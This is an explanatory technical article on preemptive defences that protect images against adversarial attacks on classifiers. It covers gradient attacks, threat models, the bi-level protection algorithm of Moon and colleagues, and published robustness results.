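# Preemptive defences against adversarial attacks on deep networks: how they work, what they cost and whether they transfer

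## What a preemptive defence is

A preemptive defence protects an image, or some other input to a neural network, by changing it slightly before an attacker can reach it. The attacker also makes a small change, such as altering a few shades in a photograph, so that a network that had classified it correctly now gets it wrong, while a person notices nothing. Researchers call the attacker's change an adversarial perturbation and the altered image an adversarial example. The defender's earlier change, called the protective perturbation, is meant to make the later attack fail. This approach is also called "proactive defence" or "preemptive robustification".

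A preemptive defence requires the defender to hold the image before the attacker does. *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks* (Moon, An and Song, 2022) bases its method on such a case. A user uploads a photo to a social media service, which runs a classifier to tag it. An attacker intercepts the photo on the way, perturbs it and sends it on, causing the service to attach a wrong and possibly insulting tag. Because the user has the photo first, software on the user's side can modify it before upload and discard the original, so the attacker only ever sees the modified version.

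The target model is the network that finally classifies the photo. Moon and colleagues computed the protection on the target itself. *Fast Preemption* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) computes it on a substitute network, called the surrogate, and so needs no access to the target. It therefore relies on transfer, meaning that an effect computed on one network persists on another.

A preemptive defence aims to keep a model's answer right, whereas some protections for photos aim to make models fail. *DiffVax* (Ozden, Kara and colleagues, 2026) adds faint noise to a picture so that image-editing models fail on it. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys a family of methods whose goal is "induced model failure".

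### Loss, gradient and budget

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one per colour channel per pixel, usually between 0 and 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for networks that classify the ImageNet photo collection, has 150,528 numbers. The network uses these numbers to compute a score for every possible class, turns the scores into probabilities, and predicts the class with the highest probability.

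The loss measures how poorly that output fits a given label. Most work in this area uses the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.3 when it is 0.1.

Training adjusts the network's weights over many examples to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input makes this easy. It has one entry for each number in the image, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. The attacker can therefore raise the loss by brightening a pixel's channel where its entry is positive and darkening it where the entry is negative. Backpropagation, which training already uses, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network.

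Without some limit the attacker could paste in a different picture, so researchers set a budget, written ε (epsilon), on the size of the change, which they measure with a norm. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The main public leaderboard uses l-infinity budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (a standard set of 32-by-32 images) and 4/255 for ImageNet, and an l2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 (Bunzel 2026, *VanillaBench*). Image files usually store 256 levels per channel, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by up to eight levels.

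The two norms permit quite different changes. Moving all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an l2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the usual l2 budget of 0.5. That l2 budget allows someone to change a single number by half of its full range, which the l-infinity rule forbids. A robustness figure therefore means little without its norm and its ε. In a preemptive defence, the defender also works under a budget, since the protected photo still has to look like the original.

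### How gradient attacks work

The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its label, L the loss and ∇ₓ L the gradient just described. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient and changes every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues used linear models, where the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, to explain why such a crude method works so well. Each small change shifts the score slightly in the same direction, so the total shift grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than ε. Random noise of the same size has no such effect because its changes mostly cancel. FGSM was tested with ε = 0.25 on MNIST,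 a collection of handwritten digits. A simple softmax classifier, which is close to linear, misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, and a small neural network misclassified 89.4%.

Deep networks are not linear, and a direction that raises the loss at the starting image may stop doing so a short way off. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking many smaller steps and computing the gradient afresh after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write a step as

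xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection: whenever a step carries the image outside the budget, Π moves it back to the nearest permitted point. In l-infinity that amounts to clipping each number. Attackers often start from a random point within the budget and may run the whole procedure several times. For an l2 budget the step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, in place of its signs.

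Plain PGD can miss adversarial examples that a better-tuned gradient attack finds, although Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network able to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that relies only on gradients. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced these failures to the fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can round to zero when the network is extremely confident, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. The paper introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with preset settings: two self-adjusting versions of PGD, a third gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs. In all but two cases across more than 50 published models, AutoAttack found lower robustness than the original papers had reported.

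AutoAttack became the usual test because it needs no tuning, which makes results comparable between papers, and because the RobustBench leaderboard ranks models by it. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that it tests a single budget and does not show how far its result is from the true worst case. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, invite attacks designed against a particular defence, to catch models that withstand AutoAttack but not other attacks. Papers generally report both clean accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly with no attack, and robust accuracy, the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack.

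### Before, during or after

Liang and Pun (2026), in *Fast Preemptive Robustification*, sort defences by when they act. The oldest family acts during training. Its main method is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as a two-level problem of finding the weights that minimise the loss under the perturbations that maximise it. Networks trained this way are called robust models, and the rest are called standard models. Adversarial training makes networks more robust but lowers their accuracy on unattacked images. Bunzel compared robust models from RobustBench with standard models of the same or a closely related architecture and found that this accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 percentage points for CIFAR-10 under the l2 budget and up to 17.5 for CIFAR-100,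 a similar dataset with a hundred classes.

Other defences act after the attack, on the input the classifier receives. They may try to remove the perturbation from the image, distort the image enough to disrupt the perturbation, flag the image as suspicious, or combine several predictions into a safer one. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning how researchers bypassed ten detection methods in one study and thirteen assorted defences in another. Its list of approaches that have held up contains adversarial training, randomised smoothing (which takes the most likely prediction over many noisy copies of the input) and formal verification, but not preemptive defence.

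A preemptive defence is applied between the stages at which the other two families act, when the model is already in service and the image is in storage or on its way there. Liang and Pun describe this as moving the burden from the model to the sample. The defender works on one image at a time and can fit the change to it, so the developer doesn't have to make one network robust for every possible input. The families can be combined, and in published results they often are. For example, Wang and colleagues test preemptive protection on robust models, so their figures show what it adds to adversarial training.

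Wang and colleagues use "forward" and "backward" for two ways of optimising the input on a surrogate. These differ from the usual forward pass, which computes a network's output from its input, and backward pass, which computes gradients. A forward step changes the image to lower the surrogate's loss directly. A backward step simulates an attack on the surrogate, then moves the image the opposite way. The label in that loss is normally predicted by a network called the labelling classifier, since nobody has labelled the user's photo by hand. Both kinds of step alter only pixels, and the target model later processes the finished image as it would any other, with no change to its weights or computation. Some other defences, including some also called "proactive", modify a network's own forward pass or gradients.

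### An example with two numbers

For example, suppose a model takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes the score 2x₁ − x₂, where a positive score means a correct answer. The input is (0.2, 0.2), and the attacker and defender each have an l-infinity budget of 0.1.

The score rises with x₁ and falls with x₂, so the attacker's best move is to lower x₁ by 0.1 and raise x₂ by 0.1. The change in x₁ lowers the score by 0.2 and the change in x₂ lowers it by 0.1, for a total of 0.3. The defender's best move is to make the opposite changes, which raise the score by 0.3.

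| Input | x₁ | x₂ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | correct |
| Original, then attacked | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | wrong |
| Protected | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | correct |
| Protected, then attacked | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | correct |

In the last row, the attacker uses its whole budget to return to the original input. Moon and colleagues define the robust region as the set of inputs for which no perturbation within the attacker's budget can change the answer. A preemptive defence succeeds if it can move the input into the part of that region with the right label without exceeding its own budget. Here that part contains every input with a score above 0.3, and the defence moved the input into it by raising the score from 0.2 to 0.5. A defender with a budget of only 0.02 would have reached 0.26, and the attack would still have worked.

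A forward step and a backward step give the same result on this model because the gradient is the same everywhere, so reversing the best attack is the same as raising the score directly. In a deep network the gradient varies between points, so the two steps can produce different images.

The outcome in this example also depends on which point the attacker measures from. A defence-unaware attacker may know everything about the target model but doesn't know that the input was modified. This attacker takes (0.3, 0.1) for the original and can get no further than (0.2, 0.2). A defence-aware attacker knows about the modification and may try to work out where the original was. If that succeeds, the modification gives no protection, because the attacker can submit (0.1, 0.3), which is within 0.1 of the original and which the model gets wrong.

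Wang and colleagues measure the attacker's budget from the protected image in their main tests. They observe that an attacked image can then be up to 2ε from the original, and regard this as the harder test for the defence. Under the two-number model, measuring from the original seems harder, because an attacker who may choose any point within ε of the original can always use the adversarial example that worked before the image was protected. The protection then holds only as long as the attacker cannot find out what the original was.

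## Deciding whether a preemptive defence can help

A defender can rule out many uses of a preemptive defence before computing any protection. The defence fails if the attacker gets to the image before the defender does, and it barely helps an ordinary, non-robust target model against gradient attacks. Published robust accuracies can also mislead, because researchers measure the attacker's budget from two different points.

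### Who holds the image first

In the upload case, Moon and colleagues assume a "man in the middle" who knows the classifier, including its weights, but can alter the photo only in transit, after the user's software has protected it. Frosio and Kautz (2023), in *The Best Defense is a Good Offense*, assume the same order of events for A5, their family of preemptive methods. Their attacker may know everything about the classifier and the network that computes the protection, but cannot alter the image before transmission or interfere with that network while it runs. The protection therefore has to run somewhere secure, such as the camera's firmware. Wang and colleagues also exclude attacks on the camera and on the software supply chain. A preemptive defence cannot help if malware on a phone edits each photo as the camera saves it, because the photo is altered before it is protected.

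Many familiar attacks fall outside this setting because the attacker supplies the image. Someone who alters a banned picture to get it past a content filter won't run protective software on it first. A patch stuck on a road sign changes the scene before any camera records it. The service can't solve this by protecting images on arrival, because the protection takes its label from a classifier's prediction. If an attack has already succeeded, that prediction is wrong and the protection reinforces it. In the earlier two-number example, the attacked input (0.1, 0.3) has a score of −0.1, and a defender who trusted the resulting prediction would push the score down to −0.4.

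Sometimes the defender controls the object in front of the camera. Frosio and Kautz redrew 62 printed characters so that simulated scans of them would resist tampering in transit. They report that certified error, the share of images for which their method could not rule out a successful attack, fell from 13.85% to 11.84% with a robustly trained classifier, and to 4.20% when they retrained the classifier together with the characters.

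The attacker also must not be able to get the original, so a photo that already appears in an older post or a shared album is a poor candidate for preemptive defence.

Signing the file may be a simpler remedy. If the user's software can sign it and the service can check the signature, the service can reject any file that changed on the way, and nobody has to alter the photo. A preemptive defence makes most sense when the service doesn't check signatures.

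### Definitions of preemptive robustness

Moon and colleagues give three definitions. They write c(x) for the class that the target model assigns to image x, and B_ε(x) for the set of all images within distance ε of x in the chosen norm. The robust region described earlier is then

R_ε(c) = { x : c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ in B_ε(x) }

The formula does not require the answer to be right, since a network can misclassify an image and go on misclassifying everything near it.

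The definition for a defence-unaware attacker therefore includes the true class. Let xₒ be the original image, y its true class and δ the defender's budget. The original is preemptively robust if there is some image xᵣ such that

- xᵣ is within δ of xₒ,
- c(xᵣ) = y, and
- xᵣ is in R_ε(c).

This definition depends only on the image, the classifier and the two budgets, so a suitable xᵣ may exist even if a particular algorithm misses it. Checking that an image lies in the robust region is also hard with a deep network, so most researchers attack the protected image and count it as robust if the attack fails. A stronger attack might still succeed. Frosio and Kautz instead compute bounds on the network's output over all of B_ε(xᵣ). If the bounds show that the correct class always scores highest, no attack within the budget can succeed. The bounds are often loose, so the method may fail to certify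 a robust image.

For a defence-aware attacker, Moon and colleagues bring in the two algorithms. The defender's algorithm turns xₒ into xᵣ. The attacker's algorithm, designed with knowledge of the defender's, turns xᵣ into an attacked image xₐ. The protection counts as successful if either

- c(xₐ) = y, or
- xₐ is more than ε away from xₒ.

A defence's success is always measured against one attack algorithm, and a better algorithm can overturn that result. The distance condition also means that an attack can fool the classifier and still count as a failure, because the attacked image is too far from the original, which the attacker never saw.

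(Moon and colleagues call the unaware attacker "grey-box" and the aware one "white-box".)

### Two ways to measure the attacker's budget

Under these definitions, an unaware attacker must stay within ε of the protected image, and an aware attacker must stay within ε of the original. Moon and colleagues report results for both, using adversarially trained models, AutoAttack and equal budgets for attacker and defender. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

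| Images and budget | No protection | Unaware attacker, measured from protected image | Aware attacker, measured from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 51.68 | 81.70 | 86.72 |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 71.21 | 83.56 | 79.48 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 27.52 | 47.14 | 56.24 |
| ImageNet, l2, 3.0 | 27.58 | 43.32 | 37.49 |

In the l-infinity rows, the aware attacker does less damage than the unaware one. It leaves the models at their clean accuracies of 86.72% and 56.24%. Moon and colleagues attribute this partly to the norm, because a single pixel outside the allowed range is enough to break an l-infinity limit. On CIFAR-10, the attacker has to bring all 3,072 numbers within 8/255 of values it can only estimate. The l2 limit allows a few large errors if the rest are small, and there the aware attacker does more damage than the unaware one.

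An attacker who had the originals would reduce the figures in the last column to those in the "no protection" column. For CIFAR-10 under l-infinity, accuracy on the same protected images could therefore be anywhere from 51.68% to 86.72%, depending on how much the attacker can work out about the originals. A service will attach the wrong tag to a misclassified photo whether or not the photo is within 8/255 of a file that no longer exists, so 86.72% overstates the protection a defender can rely on.

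Measuring from the protected image xᵣ shows how well the defence has placed it. Knowing about the defence gives the attacker no extra options under this rule, which already covers every image within ε of xᵣ. But the rule leaves out some images that a real attacker would use. An adversarial example within ε of the original looks as natural as any other, yet it can be as far as δ + ε from the protected image. A defender who fears an aware attacker can cover all such cases by attacking the protected image with a budget of δ + ε. That test is harsh because it also admits images far from the original, but it doesn't depend on anyone's skill at guessing the original.

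Frosio and Kautz measure from the protected image, as Wang and colleagues do in their main tests. Liang and Pun (2026) state the same rule in the threat model of *Efficient Preemptive Robustification with Image Sharpening*, an earlier version of their paper. The figures in the unaware column can be compared with theirs if the norm, budget, attack and target model also match.

### Whether the target is robust enough

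Even when events happen in the right order, the choice of target model can determine whether the defence helps. In the latest version of their paper, Wang and colleagues protected CIFAR-10 images and then attacked them using PGD computed on the target model, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The targets were one robust model, XCiT-L12, and two standard models. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

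| Protection | XCiT-L12 (robust) | WideResNet-28-10 (standard) | ResNet-56 (standard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Moon and colleagues' method, robust surrogate | 72.2 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| Wang and colleagues' method, robust surrogate | 78.7 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Wang and colleagues' method, target as its own surrogate | not tested | 0.6 | 4.3 |

The protection adds 18.5 points on the robust model but less than two on either standard model. Clean accuracy on WideResNet-28-10 still rose from 94.8% to 95.7% with the robust surrogate, so a defender who checked only unattacked images would think the method was working.

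Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the standard models, which they say have so many workable adversarial perturbations within the budget that one protective perturbation can block only a few. In the last row of the table, accuracy stayed near zero even though the surrogate and target were the same network. This is evidence against the obvious alternative explanation, that protection computed on one network transferred badly to another.

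Frosio and Kautz found the same failure with a different method. They computed the protection on the target itself, using the true labels, for MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. A standard classifier got 89.02% of unprotected digits wrong against AutoAttack with a budget of 0.1. Protecting the digits with a budget of 0.4, four times the attacker's, reduced this only to 85.93%. On a classifier trained to resist attacks of 0.1, the same protection cut the error from 2.00% to 0.53%.

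They explain the results by proposing that robust training creates valleys in which the classification stays correct, wide enough to hold the image plus both the defender's and the attacker's changes. The defence moves the image towards the middle of its valley. If the valley is narrower than the attacker's reach, the middle is no safer than the edge, and a bigger defence budget doesn't help. In Moon and colleagues' terms, the robust region near the image is then empty.

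The width account fits some results that "many perturbations" leaves vague. For instance, a classifier's robustness has to match the size of the attack. When Frosio and Kautz raised the attack to 0.3, the classifier trained for 0.1 still got 83.49% of digits wrong under the strongest protection, while the error of one trained for 0.3 fell from 7.06% to 2.74%. Smaller attacks should also leave more room for a defence on a standard model, and Liang and Pun found that sharpening an image helps more against smaller attacks when the attacker has full access to a standard target.

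Neither experiment rules out that standard models have robust points near their inputs. Wang and colleagues' method takes only two update steps. Frosio and Kautz search for longer, but they guide the search with certified bounds, which are so loose for a standard classifier that they certify none of its answers. A long search that simulated attacks directly on the standard network might find more robust points.

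A preemptive defence can still help when robust accuracy starts low. Moon and colleagues also protected images for classifiers with randomised smoothing, which take a vote over many noisy copies of the input. On ImageNet, with an l2 budget of 3.0, protection raised one such classifier's accuracy under PGD with ten restarts from 8.61% to 57.24% against the unaware attacker. Part of the gain could reflect a weak attack, since noise makes gradients harder to estimate. But certified accuracy, which doesn't depend on the attack, also rose from 12.68% to 27.89% on a classifier with heavier noise. Voting over noisy copies may remove small pockets of wrong answers and leave wide regions of right ones, even if many photos start near the edge. The defender needs such a region close enough to move the image into, and high robust accuracy before protection is a good but imperfect sign of one.

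A defender who must use a standard model can combine preemptive protection with input purification. Wang and colleagues placed DiffPure, which uses an image-generating model to remove perturbations from the input, in front of the standard WideResNet-28-10. Robust accuracy was 87.5% with the purifier alone and 93.3% with preemptive protection added. These figures apply to a determined attacker only if the attack used in the test accounted for the purifier as well as the classifier.

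A defender who controls both the classifier and the network that produces the protection can do better by retraining them together. For the MNIST classifier trained for attacks of size 0.1 and attacked at 0.3, with a defence budget of 0.3, Frosio and Kautz reduced the error to 0.96%, compared with 85.54% when they left the classifier fixed. The classifier needed some robustness to begin with, as every run that started from the standard classifier ended with an error of 88.66%, about the same as giving one answer for every digit.

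All of this concerns attackers who can compute gradients on the target network. Liang and Pun report that preemptive defence also clearly helps standard models against attacks transferred from another network.

### A decision procedure

1. Trace the image from capture to classification and find the earliest point at which an attacker could change it. If the defender's software can't act before that point, choose adversarial training or another defence that works on inputs the attacker has already touched.
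2. Search for other copies of the original. If an attacker could obtain one, expect no protection from an attacker who knows about the defence.
3. Fix the norm and both budgets. Measure the attack from the protected image, and add a run at δ + ε if the defence is likely to become known.
4. Run AutoAttack on the target without protection, at the budget the attacker is likely to have. A result near zero is a warning, particularly for a standard model without smoothing.
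5. Protect a few hundred images using the target as its own surrogate, or the most similar network available, and attack them again. If robust accuracy barely moves, replace or retrain the target before spending time on the choice of surrogate. If the attacker has no access to the target's gradients, use transferred attacks for this trial.

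## Computing the protection by descent or by a simulated attack

The simplest way to compute a protective perturbation is to run a gradient attack in reverse, changing the input to lower the loss. *Unadversarial Examples* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) did this for objects that a camera would later photograph. The bi-level method of Moon and colleagues simulates an attack on the image in every round and lowers the loss that the attack reaches. It needs much more computation but, unlike unadversarial examples, is designed to resist an attacker.

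### Lowering the loss directly

Salman and colleagues start from cases where the person who builds a vision system also controls what the camera looks at. A drone operator can repaint the landing pad, and a factory can print a pattern on its parts. Where an attacker would maximise the loss, the designer looks for the change p that minimises it:

p* = argmin L(x + p, y), over all permitted changes p

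Here y is the true label, which the designer knows. The designer may only apply a sticker or a new surface texture, because nobody controls every pixel the camera will record.

For stickers, the algorithm optimises one patch per class on an existing classifier, whose weights stay fixed. The patch starts as random noise. At each step, the algorithm pastes it onto training photos of that class at a random position, size and angle, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch's pixels, and adjusts each pixel slightly to lower the loss. For three-dimensional objects, the algorithm optimises the texture, rendering a computer model of the object in random poses against random backgrounds. The renderer has no usable gradient, so the algorithm approximates one by tracking which point of the texture lands on which pixel, ignoring effects such as lighting.

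On ImageNet, a patch covering 5% of the picture raised a standard classifier's accuracy by 26.3% on ordinary photos. It added an average of 31.7 percentage points on ImageNet-C, which contains the same photos with 15 kinds of damage such as blur and noise. Neither the classifier nor the patches had been trained on this damage. But each photo received the patch for its true class, so the classifier may have been recognising the patch more than the object. A designer who knows what the object is can still use such a patch. Salman and colleagues compared the patches with QR codes, which could also identify the object, and found that QR codes read by ordinary decoding software did much worse on the damaged photos.

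They also tested textures in a simulator. A classifier recognised a warplane, a minibus, a container ship and a truck more often with the optimised textures, including in simulated bad weather. A simulated drone landed faster and more reliably on an optimised pad. Finally, they printed patches on an inkjet printer, taped them to four real objects and photographed each object in 18 poses. The number of photos classified correctly rose from 4 to 15 for a toy racing car, from 12 to 15 for a toy plane, from 7 to 10 for a coffee pot and from 4 to 8 for an eggnog carton. (The table gives the car's starting accuracy as 22%, but one caption gives 27%, a difference of one photo.) Apart from the car's, these gains are only three or four photos each.

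None of these tests includes an attacker. Fog and poor printing can hurt a classifier, but nobody selects them to do the most damage possible within a budget. Moon and colleagues describe Salman and colleagues' work as the closest to their own and give the lack of an attacker as the main difference.

### Why a low loss is not enough

An image can have a low loss and still be close to images that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a classifier takes one number and answers correctly between 0.2 and 0.6, with its highest confidence at 0.25. The input is 0.28, and the defender and attacker can each move it by up to 0.1. A defender who only minimizes the loss moves the input to 0.25, and the attacker can then push it down to 0.15, where the answer is wrong. A defender who allows for the attack would move the input to 0.35, where the loss is higher. The attacker can then reach only 0.25 to 0.45,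 where every answer is right.

*Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024), the latest version of the Fast Preemption paper, turns unadversarial examples into a preemptive defence by applying descent to a whole digital image. On the robust model XCiT-L12, this raised robust accuracy under PGD only from 60.2% to 61.7%, while Moon and colleagues' bi-level method reached 72.2%. In a comparison under AutoAttack, descent reached 74.0% and the bi-level method 82.2%.

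Descent can do better than this. On another robust target, Wang and colleagues raised robust accuracy under PGD from 77.1% to 86.1% with a single descent step, slightly more than the 85.8% they got from a single step based on a simulated attack. They found that longer descent overfits the surrogate, so its loss keeps falling but the benefit no longer transfers to the target. It is therefore reasonable to try a short descent first, and unreliable to use the surrogate's falling loss to decide when to stop.

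### The bi-level objective

Moon and colleagues derive their objective from their definition of preemptive robustness against an unaware attacker. The defender keeps the protected image xᵣ within δ of the original xₒ and minimises the sum of two penalties. The first is 1 if the class is wrong, and the second is 1 if any image within ε of xᵣ gets a different class from xᵣ.

The classifier's own prediction for the original, c(xₒ), stands in for the true class. Penalties of 0 or 1 have no useful gradient, so Moon and colleagues replace them with the cross-entropy loss. The quantity to minimise becomes

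h(xᵣ) = L(xᵣ, c(xₒ)) + max L(xₐ, c(xᵣ))

where the maximum is over all images xₐ within ε of xᵣ. They then simplify this to a single term:

h̃(xᵣ) = max L(xₐ, c(xₒ))

They justify the simplification for low values of h̃. The attacker can leave xᵣ unchanged, so the loss at xᵣ can't exceed h̃. If h̃ is below 0.69, the classifier gives c(xₒ) a probability above one half at xᵣ, so c(xᵣ) and c(xₒ) are the same class. Both terms of h are then at most h̃, so h is at most twice h̃.

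The 0.69 threshold can also be used to check whether xᵣ is in the robust region. It is if the highest loss within the attacker's reach is below 0.69, because every image there then gets the class c(xₒ). Moon and colleagues report that 99.3% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images met the threshold after protection. In practice, the highest loss has to be estimated with an attack, and a stronger attack may find a higher one. Under AutoAttack, Moon and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models kept at most 96.5% of their correct answers on protected images.

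The full problem is to choose the xᵣ within δ of xₒ that minimises the highest loss any xₐ within ε of xᵣ can reach. Like adversarial training, it is "bi-level", with one optimisation inside another, but the defender adjusts one image instead of the network's weights.

### The algorithm

1. Run the classifier on the original and keep its prediction c(xₒ) as the label. Set xᵣ to xₒ or to a random point within δ of it. (A random point makes it harder for an aware attacker to reconstruct the original.)
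2. Add random noise to xᵣ, within ε, to get a starting point for the simulated attack.
3. Take T steps of PGD from there. Each step raises the loss on the label and then projects the result back to within ε of xᵣ. The last image is xₐ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh noise until there are N attacked images. Compute the gradient of the loss at each one and average the gradients.
5. Subtract β times the average gradient from xᵣ, where β is the step size, and project the result back to within δ of xₒ.
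6. Go back to step 2 with the new xᵣ, for a fixed number of rounds.

Moon and colleagues run 100 rounds with T = 20 attack steps of size ε/4. They set N to 1, so there is no averaging, but each round still starts from different noise. For l-infinity budgets, they replace the projection in step 5 with a change of variables that keeps every pixel within the budget, and they update the image with RMSProp, an optimiser that adjusts its own step sizes. They tuned β separately for each norm and dataset, and for the unsmoothed classifiers the chosen values ranged from 0.001 to 0.1. β will probably need tuning again for new images.

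Wang and colleagues classify this as a purely backward method. Their own backward step differs slightly because it subtracts the whole displacement that the attack produced, xₐ − xᵣ, whereas Moon and colleagues subtract the gradient at the point where the attack ended.

### Leaving out second derivatives

The update in step 5 uses an approximate gradient. Moving xᵣ also moves the start of the simulated attack, which changes the gradient at every later attack step. An exact calculation would differentiate through all T steps. Each step already contains a gradient, so this would introduce second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes as the image changes. Moon and colleagues leave them out by treating the attack as a fixed displacement, computing the gradient at xₐ and applying it to xᵣ.

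This shortcut is theoretically justified if the attack has found the worst perturbation, because the gradient at that point is then also the gradient of the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues use the same reasoning in adversarial training, where they update the weights with the gradient at the attacked image.

The shortcut doesn't change the result under an l-infinity budget, because the attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry. A very small change in the image almost never flips a sign, so the second derivatives have no effect.

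Under an l2 budget, each attack step divides the gradient g by its length ‖g‖. Moon and colleagues show that going back through one such step can multiply the size of the exact update gradient by as much as

1 + ασ/‖g‖

where α is the attack's step size and σ measures how sharply the loss curves. As the protection takes effect, the loss flattens and ‖g‖ approaches zero, so this factor can become very large. If it were 1.5 at every step, the limit after 20 steps would be about 3,300 times the original size. The researchers ran both versions on one CIFAR-10 image. With exact gradients the updates were unstable and the protection failed, while the approximation succeeded. One image is thin evidence, but the approximation also saves a good deal of memory, because the software doesn't have to store the whole attack in order to differentiate it.

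### Training a classifier for protected images

Moon and colleagues also train classifiers so that more images have a robust point nearby. Their scheme, preemptively robust training, adds a step to ordinary adversarial training by replacing each training image with a protected version before attacking it. The scheme uses the true labels, which are available during training.

Running the full bi-level algorithm on every training image would take too long. The scheme therefore computes the protected version by plain descent, as for unadversarial examples, and takes only one step. On CIFAR-10, that adds one gradient computation to the ten that the simulated attack already needs. (The formula in the paper defines the attacked training image as one that minimises the loss. This looks like a misprint, because the accompanying algorithm raises the loss.)

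Adversarial training is designed to keep the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, away from every original image, and this lowers clean accuracy. Preemptively robust training allows an original to lie near the boundary as long as its protected version is far from it. Moon and colleagues found that this preserved more clean accuracy, as they had expected.

The drawback is that the classifier may then depend on protection. An unprotected original near the decision boundary is easy to attack, and the published results don't include these classifiers' robust accuracy on unprotected images. A service that receives both protected and unprotected photos should measure this accuracy before adopting the scheme.

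### Results against an unaware attacker

The table adds classifiers from preemptively robust training to the earlier AutoAttack results against an unaware attacker. It gives robust accuracy in per cent.

| Images and budget | Adversarial training, no protection | Adversarial training, protected | Preemptively robust training, protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 51.68 | 81.70 | 82.88 |
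| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 71.21 | 83.56 | 89.32 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 27.52 | 47.14 | 48.24 |
| ImageNet, l2, 3.0 | 27.58 | 43.32 | 43.60 |

Most of the improvement comes from changing the images. The new training adds 5.76 points for CIFAR-10 under l2 and little more than a point elsewhere. It raises the clean accuracy of protected ImageNet photos more, from 56.24% to 61.01% in the l-infinity test and from 55.05% to 61.60% in the l2 test. The retrained ImageNet classifiers therefore start with more correct answers but lose a larger share of them to the attack. In the l-infinity test, the retrained model kept 79% of its correct answers, compared with 84% for the adversarially trained one.

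Clean accuracy also limits what protection can achieve, because the algorithm reinforces whatever class the model already predicted. On CIFAR-10 under l-infinity, the adversarially trained model classifies 86.72% of images correctly both before and after protection. Its robust accuracy is 86.23% against PGD, the attack that the algorithm simulates, and 81.70% against AutoAttack. The gap is wider on ImageNet, where robust accuracy is 55.79% against PGD and 47.14% against AutoAttack. A defender who tested only with PGD would therefore overestimate the protection.

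### Protecting images for smoothed classifiers

Randomised smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of an image, here with Gaussian noise. If the winning answer is common enough, a theorem guarantees that no change to the image within a certain l2 distance can alter the result.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the guaranteed distance is

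R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. In practice, software estimates the probabilities from samples and uses a conservative lower limit for p_A and upper limit for p_B.

Moon and colleagues certified CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25 at a distance of 0.5. With only two possible answers, a certificate at that distance requires about 97.7% of the noisy copies to agree. Their ImageNet test, with σ = 1.0 and a distance of 3.0, requires about 99.9%. For many photos, the network classifies most of the noisy copies correctly, but not enough of them to reach these percentages. Preemptive protection can help by altering such a photo so that more of its noisy copies agree.

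The bi-level algorithm needs one change for this. Because a count of votes over the noisy copies has no useful gradient, the simulated attack averages the copies' class probabilities and raises the loss on that average. Moon and colleagues used five copies to compute the protection and 100,000 to compute the certificates.

Certified accuracy, the share of images with a correct and guaranteed answer, rose from 55.58% to 77.95% on CIFAR-10 and from 12.68% to 27.89% on ImageNet. The unprotected ImageNet figure is close to the 12% that Cohen and colleagues reported at the same noise level and distance, so the gain doesn't come from a weak baseline. Clean accuracy on ImageNet also rose, from 47.02% to 52.66%. In a CIFAR-10 test with lighter noise, accuracy under PGD with ten restarts rose from 53.01% to 89.98%.

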